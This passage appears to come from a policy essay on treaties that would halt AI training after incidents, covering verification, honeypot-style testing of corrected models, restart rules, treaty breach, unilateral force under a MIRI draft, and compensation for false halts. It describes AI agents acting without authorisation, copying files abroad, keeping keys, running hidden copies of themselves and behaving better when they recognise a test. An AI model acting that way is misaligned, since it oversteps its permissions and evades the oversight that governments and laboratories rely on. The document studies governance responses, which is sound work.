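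A lack of reported incidents may also mean that nobody has looked for them. By late October, OpenAI's review of past runs had led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A count in June would presumably have missed most of this activity. The condition would also reward laboratories for weak monitoring. A fairer rating for verifiability would be medium for serious damage and low for power-seeking.

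Finke also warns that someone who wants the limits to stay could provoke incidents on purpose. If lifting the halt required a year without incidents, one successful provocation a year would keep it in place forever. But if provoked incidents didn't count, State A would blame a rival for everything its own agents did.

The technical body could make such provocation less useful by testing the corrected model itself. It would leave passwords and spare processors within reach of many copies of the model and count how often they took them. The restart would depend on that rate, so a single incident arranged by a rival would matter little. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent trials in which no copy took anything. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the tests would have to look like ordinary work.

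Longer limits also need a default. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end. This favours states that want to train. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, which helps states that want to keep the limits. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) with a years-long record of success.

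A limit on computing alone would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the original limit would match one that used 243 times as much computing when the limit was set. The gain over a thirty-day halt is only about 9%, so negotiators can largely ignore it.

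Neither plan suits a halt that begins with one incident. If a finding meant stopping for decades, a mistake would do so much harm that few governments would vote for a finding. A better restart rule would require the laboratory to identify the cause, outsiders to confirm the repair, and small runs to go well before large ones begin. OpenAI followed a similar order in August, but no outsiders confirmed the repair.

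Even regulators who agree on the problem may allow a restart at different times. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the United States followed two days later. American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and Chinese regulators did so more than a year after that. Aviation can tolerate such a gap, but a training halt probably could not, because State B would see little point in waiting once State A had restarted. The agreement therefore needs one restart decision for everyone.

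### When a state refuses to stop

In *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the prospect of being caught by an inspection system deters a government from a violation only if it also expects a response that leaves it worse off. He doubted that other governments would always have the political will to respond. North Korea's departure from the NPT is a good example of this problem.

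A refusal to halt leaves clearer evidence than power-seeking does. A large data centre's power use and heat can be detected whatever its owner says. Inspectors may have to go inside to tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, but everyone can see if the host state expels the inspectors. The parties could therefore respond to a refusal without arguing again about the agent's motives.

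Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) already gives general rules for responding to a state that refuses to comply. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more parties, the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A single party may also suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes everyone's position, and lawyers commonly give disarmament treaties as the example. Continuing to train after a finding would be a material breach, though the agent's power-seeking itself would not.

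But Article 60 is a poor remedy here, because it would let State B resume training as well, and two laboratories would then be taking the risk instead of one. The INF Treaty ended in much this way, with both sides free to build the missiles it had banned. Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions for breach, so drafters can write better ones. The parties could first cut off State A's chip supply, impose sanctions and suspend its vote, and suspend the halt itself only as a last step.

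Hardware could also make refusal harder. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, and locks that would keep chips working only while several parties approve. The locks would suit a disputed incident better, because the parties could reverse a mistaken halt by renewing their approval.

A state might also try to leave the agreement before the finding. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so a state could leave before a slow investigation ended. Scher and colleagues require twelve months and the removal or destruction of the departing state's large chip clusters. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a party that is in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. A halt agreement could follow this precedent and keep a state bound while a case about its laboratory is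 open.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

If all this fails, or there is no time for it, Article XII of the MIRI draft lets each party act alone on "credible evidence". The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party should first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must stop once the coalition certifies, or the acting party decides, that the dangerous activity has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

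Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that a state might have to strike before it exists because there would be no time afterwards. They also think no agreement can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Similar treaties leave this implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because an explicit threat deters better and a written rule can include limits. The short deadlines for disputes should give states a reason to wait for a ruling before striking.

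This is a reasonable case if the evidence is of a secret training run far above the limit. The chips, the building and the power supply are physical, and intelligence agencies have experience in finding them. The draft also avoids an argument about motive by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

Article XII is a bad rule for a disputed incident. On its face it would not apply to the hypothetical case, because State A trained its agent within the limits. But State B could claim that an agent able to copy files abroad and keep a key must have come from a hidden training run. In the earlier example, about 85% of the incidents that fail one test are benign, so a government that treated one failed test as credible evidence would usually be attacking a laboratory that had made an ordinary mistake.

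The Executive Council's later review could lead to penalties for an action that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, but the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself. The review also could not undo an airstrike, and the attacked state would judge for itself whether the action was measured. If that state had nuclear weapons, it might retaliate before the Council met. Governments that remember the strikes on Iran may also be slower to admit inspectors.

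Acting early is also legally risky. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had acted too soon when it ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had built the works to divert the river but had not yet diverted it, and only the diversion broke the treaty. A state that bombed a data centre because it expected a training run there would face a similar objection, and the consequences of being wrong would be far worse.

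Article XII would be safer if an incident alone could never justify force. It could allow force only if the technical body had confirmed a refusal to stop, or if there was direct evidence of a prohibited training run. Some governments would still strike first, but they could no longer claim that the agreement allowed it.

### Reopening a finding

A finding may turn out to be wrong in either direction. An engineer may find the missing permission six months after a halt begins, or investigators may learn that an agent cleared of power-seeking had been running a second copy of itself all along.

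The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew when the judgment was given, and the party was not negligent in missing it. The party must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. The Court has rejected every such request it has decided. This strictness protects settled borders and debts, which people rely on for generations. A training halt needs much less protection from revision, since each extra month of a halt based on a false finding does further harm.

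A halt agreement should let any party, or the technical body, reopen a case by producing a record that could change the answer to one of the factual questions. It should admit this evidence even if someone was careless with it. If State A mislaid the document showing its own permission, the other states' laboratories should not stay closed as a punishment. A different panel should hear the new evidence, because the first would be judging its own mistake. The new panel would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The halt should continue until the panel decides, because otherwise State A could keep suspending it by sending in a new document every month.

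Reopening a negative finding needs more care, because State B could use repeated requests to keep a rival under permanent investigation. Training should continue until the new panel reports, unless the evidence would justify another provisional halt. Either way, the laboratory should have to preserve its records and the model for some years after the case closes.

### Paying for a false halt

Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas on reasonable suspicion of piracy, for example. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must receive compensation for its losses, even if the boarding party acted in good faith. A similar rule in a halt agreement would compensate a laboratory that was wrongly suspected because of a coincidence, but not one that drew suspicion by hiding its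 logs.

Payment should be due whenever a provisional halt ends without a finding, unless the host state obstructed the inquiry, because investigators may never establish that a halt was a false alarm. If the complaining state had to pay, poorer countries would be afraid to complain, and a rich one could delay a rival at little expense. Paying from a common fund would avoid the first problem, and any state that complained in bad faith should pay a surcharge.

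The fund could cover wages, rent and the cost of idle chips, which accountants can check. It could not sensibly cover a lost lead, because nobody can prove what a laboratory would have built during the halt, and money would not restore its position if a country outside the agreement had caught up. Compensation would therefore make short provisional halts easier to accept, but a government that fears falling behind would still resist a long one.
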